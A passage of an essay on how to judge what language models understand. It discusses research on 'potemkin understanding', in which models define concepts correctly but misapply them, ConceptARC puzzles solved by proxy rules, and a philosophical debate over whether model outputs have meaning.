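Even a correct definition in plain English may be weak evidence of what a model can do. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It explained the scheme correctly but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

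They explain why this matters with an argument about exams. A person who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku. Because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, a few well-chosen questions can rule out all of them. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. Suppose *f* is someone's interpretation of a concept, *f*\* is the correct one and *S* is the keystone. Then for every interpretation *f* that a human might have,

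if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

Correct answers to a well-chosen set of questions can show that a person understands a concept, but they may not show this for a model, which might answer every question correctly and still misunderstand the concept in a way that no human would. This is called potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether models that could define a concept could also use it. It covered seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave a correct definition 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, a model had to say whether examples fitted the concept, produce an example under certain constraints, or edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

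| Task after a correct definition | Failure rate, all models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Producing an example | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Editing an example | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

The models misclassified about 27 or 28 per cent of the examples, which is a lot given that they had just defined the concept correctly. The reported figures for classification are twice as high. Guessing would get half of these questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1.

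Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make, but they don't report how people scored on the same tasks. Nobody who can define a haiku should fail to recognise one. Psychological biases are harder to recognise, and many students who can define the sunk cost fallacy might disagree with an expert about whether a Reddit post displays it. The comparison with humans is therefore more convincing for some concepts than others.

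Researchers also checked whether models agreed with themselves. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. But being consistent about examples evidently doesn't guarantee consistency on other tasks. In another test, models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, then graded their own answers. There o3-mini scored 0.66, worse than GPT-4o's 0.46.

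Disagreement also doesn't show which answer is wrong. Claude was once asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, but then rejected this answer when grading it. People can check the relationship by drawing a family tree, but they would have no comparable check for an unstated concept.

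These models are the opposite of chick sexers, who can sort chicks but can't say how. A definition is poor evidence that its author can use the concept, but it may still be a good definition. Evaluators can test it by seeing how well someone else sorts new cases with it.

### Right answers by unintended rules

A model's statement can also reveal that a correct answer came from an unexpected rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked three reasoning models for both the changed grid and the rule in words.

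When the models received the grids as numbers and used a medium amount of reasoning, o3 solved 77.1 per cent of the puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro 66.0 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 60.2 per cent. People, who saw the grids as pictures, solved 73.0 per cent.

Beger and colleagues found, however, that the best models' rules captured the intended concept considerably less often than people's rules did. Gemini and Claude each gave a rule that was a nearly pure proxy for the intended concept. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the colour's code number, and remove the first two. This fitted every example but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the solver had to return the middle colour. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often and take the second smallest of them, which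 happened to give the right answer.

Part of this difference may come from the format. The models received colours as numbers from 0 to 9, so they could sort by those numbers, which people looking at pictures could not do. The people also gave rules only for puzzles they had solved.

When models saw pictures, by contrast, their accuracy understated how often they found the intended rule. At medium effort, o3's accuracy fell to 5.6 per cent without extra tools and was 29.2 per cent when it could run code, yet a substantial share of the models' rules were the intended ones. The models had often found the concept but then failed to draw the grid correctly, partly because they misjudged its size. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have given the models too much credit when the tasks were presented as numbers and too little when they were presented as pictures.

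All this depends on whether the stated rule is the one the model used. Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the rule in over 90 per cent of the cases they examined, whether or not the grid was correct. This is good evidence that the rule and the answer are connected, although a model could work out the grid first and then find a rule to fit it.

Both studies tested models from 2024 and 2025, so the failure rates may be out of date. Reasoning models have since exceeded human performance on ARC-AGI-1, the harder set of puzzles that inspired ConceptARC. That doesn't show the gap has closed, because a rule like Claude's can also produce a correct grid. To check, someone would have to read the newer models' rules and test the models on puzzles where the intended rule and the proxy give different answers.

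### Do a model's words mean anything?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to treat a model's output as a statement at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if their producer has certain intentions.
2. Language models don't have those intentions.
3. So what language models produce has no literal meaning.

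They support the first step with the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose Sita thinks she sees the animal and says this, but the object is a cricket bat. Most people would say her statement is false, even if everyone around her took her to mean the cricket bat. What she said seems to depend on what she intended. The intention can be unconscious, as long as an internal representation, here her concept of the animal, explains why she said what she did.

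For the second step, they point out that a model turns "bat" into the same numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about, and that training only teaches it to predict tokens. If another community's language had the same grammar as English but completely different meanings, and its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights and outputs. They conclude that a model's outputs don't depend on meaning.

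The point about "bat" is true only of the first step of the calculation. As the model processes a sentence, the activations for "bat" change with the surrounding words, so they can differ between a sentence about a cave and one about a cricket match. There is also some evidence that such activations explain what a model writes, since swapping "spider" for "ant" inside Claude changed its answer about legs. That explanatory role is at least close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of an implicit intention. They could reply that the activations stand only for patterns among words, not for animals, and the swap doesn't settle whether they are right.

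The imaginary language is not a fair test either. What people write depends on what their words mean, which is why "spider" appears so often near "web". Meaning can affect the model only through these statistics, so holding them fixed prevents the effect the test is meant to detect.

Other philosophers reject the first step. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a word can get its meaning from its history in a community. A student who has read only one false claim about the mathematician Peano can still use his name to talk about him, and they think a model could too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do, since someone who calls a pet aardvark Napoleon is not talking about the emperor. Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their argument applies only to words that people already use. "Poornessily" has no history in any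 community, so any meaning it has must come from how the model uses it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn from meaningless text. If a model mentions bats when asked which mammals can fly, readers will take it to mean the animal and may learn something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this ersatz meaning, because readers supply it by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. Ersatz meaning might be enough for the port's planners. If a language model's description helped them predict where the next hundred containers would go, they would have a statement they could use, even if they meant something by it and the model did not.
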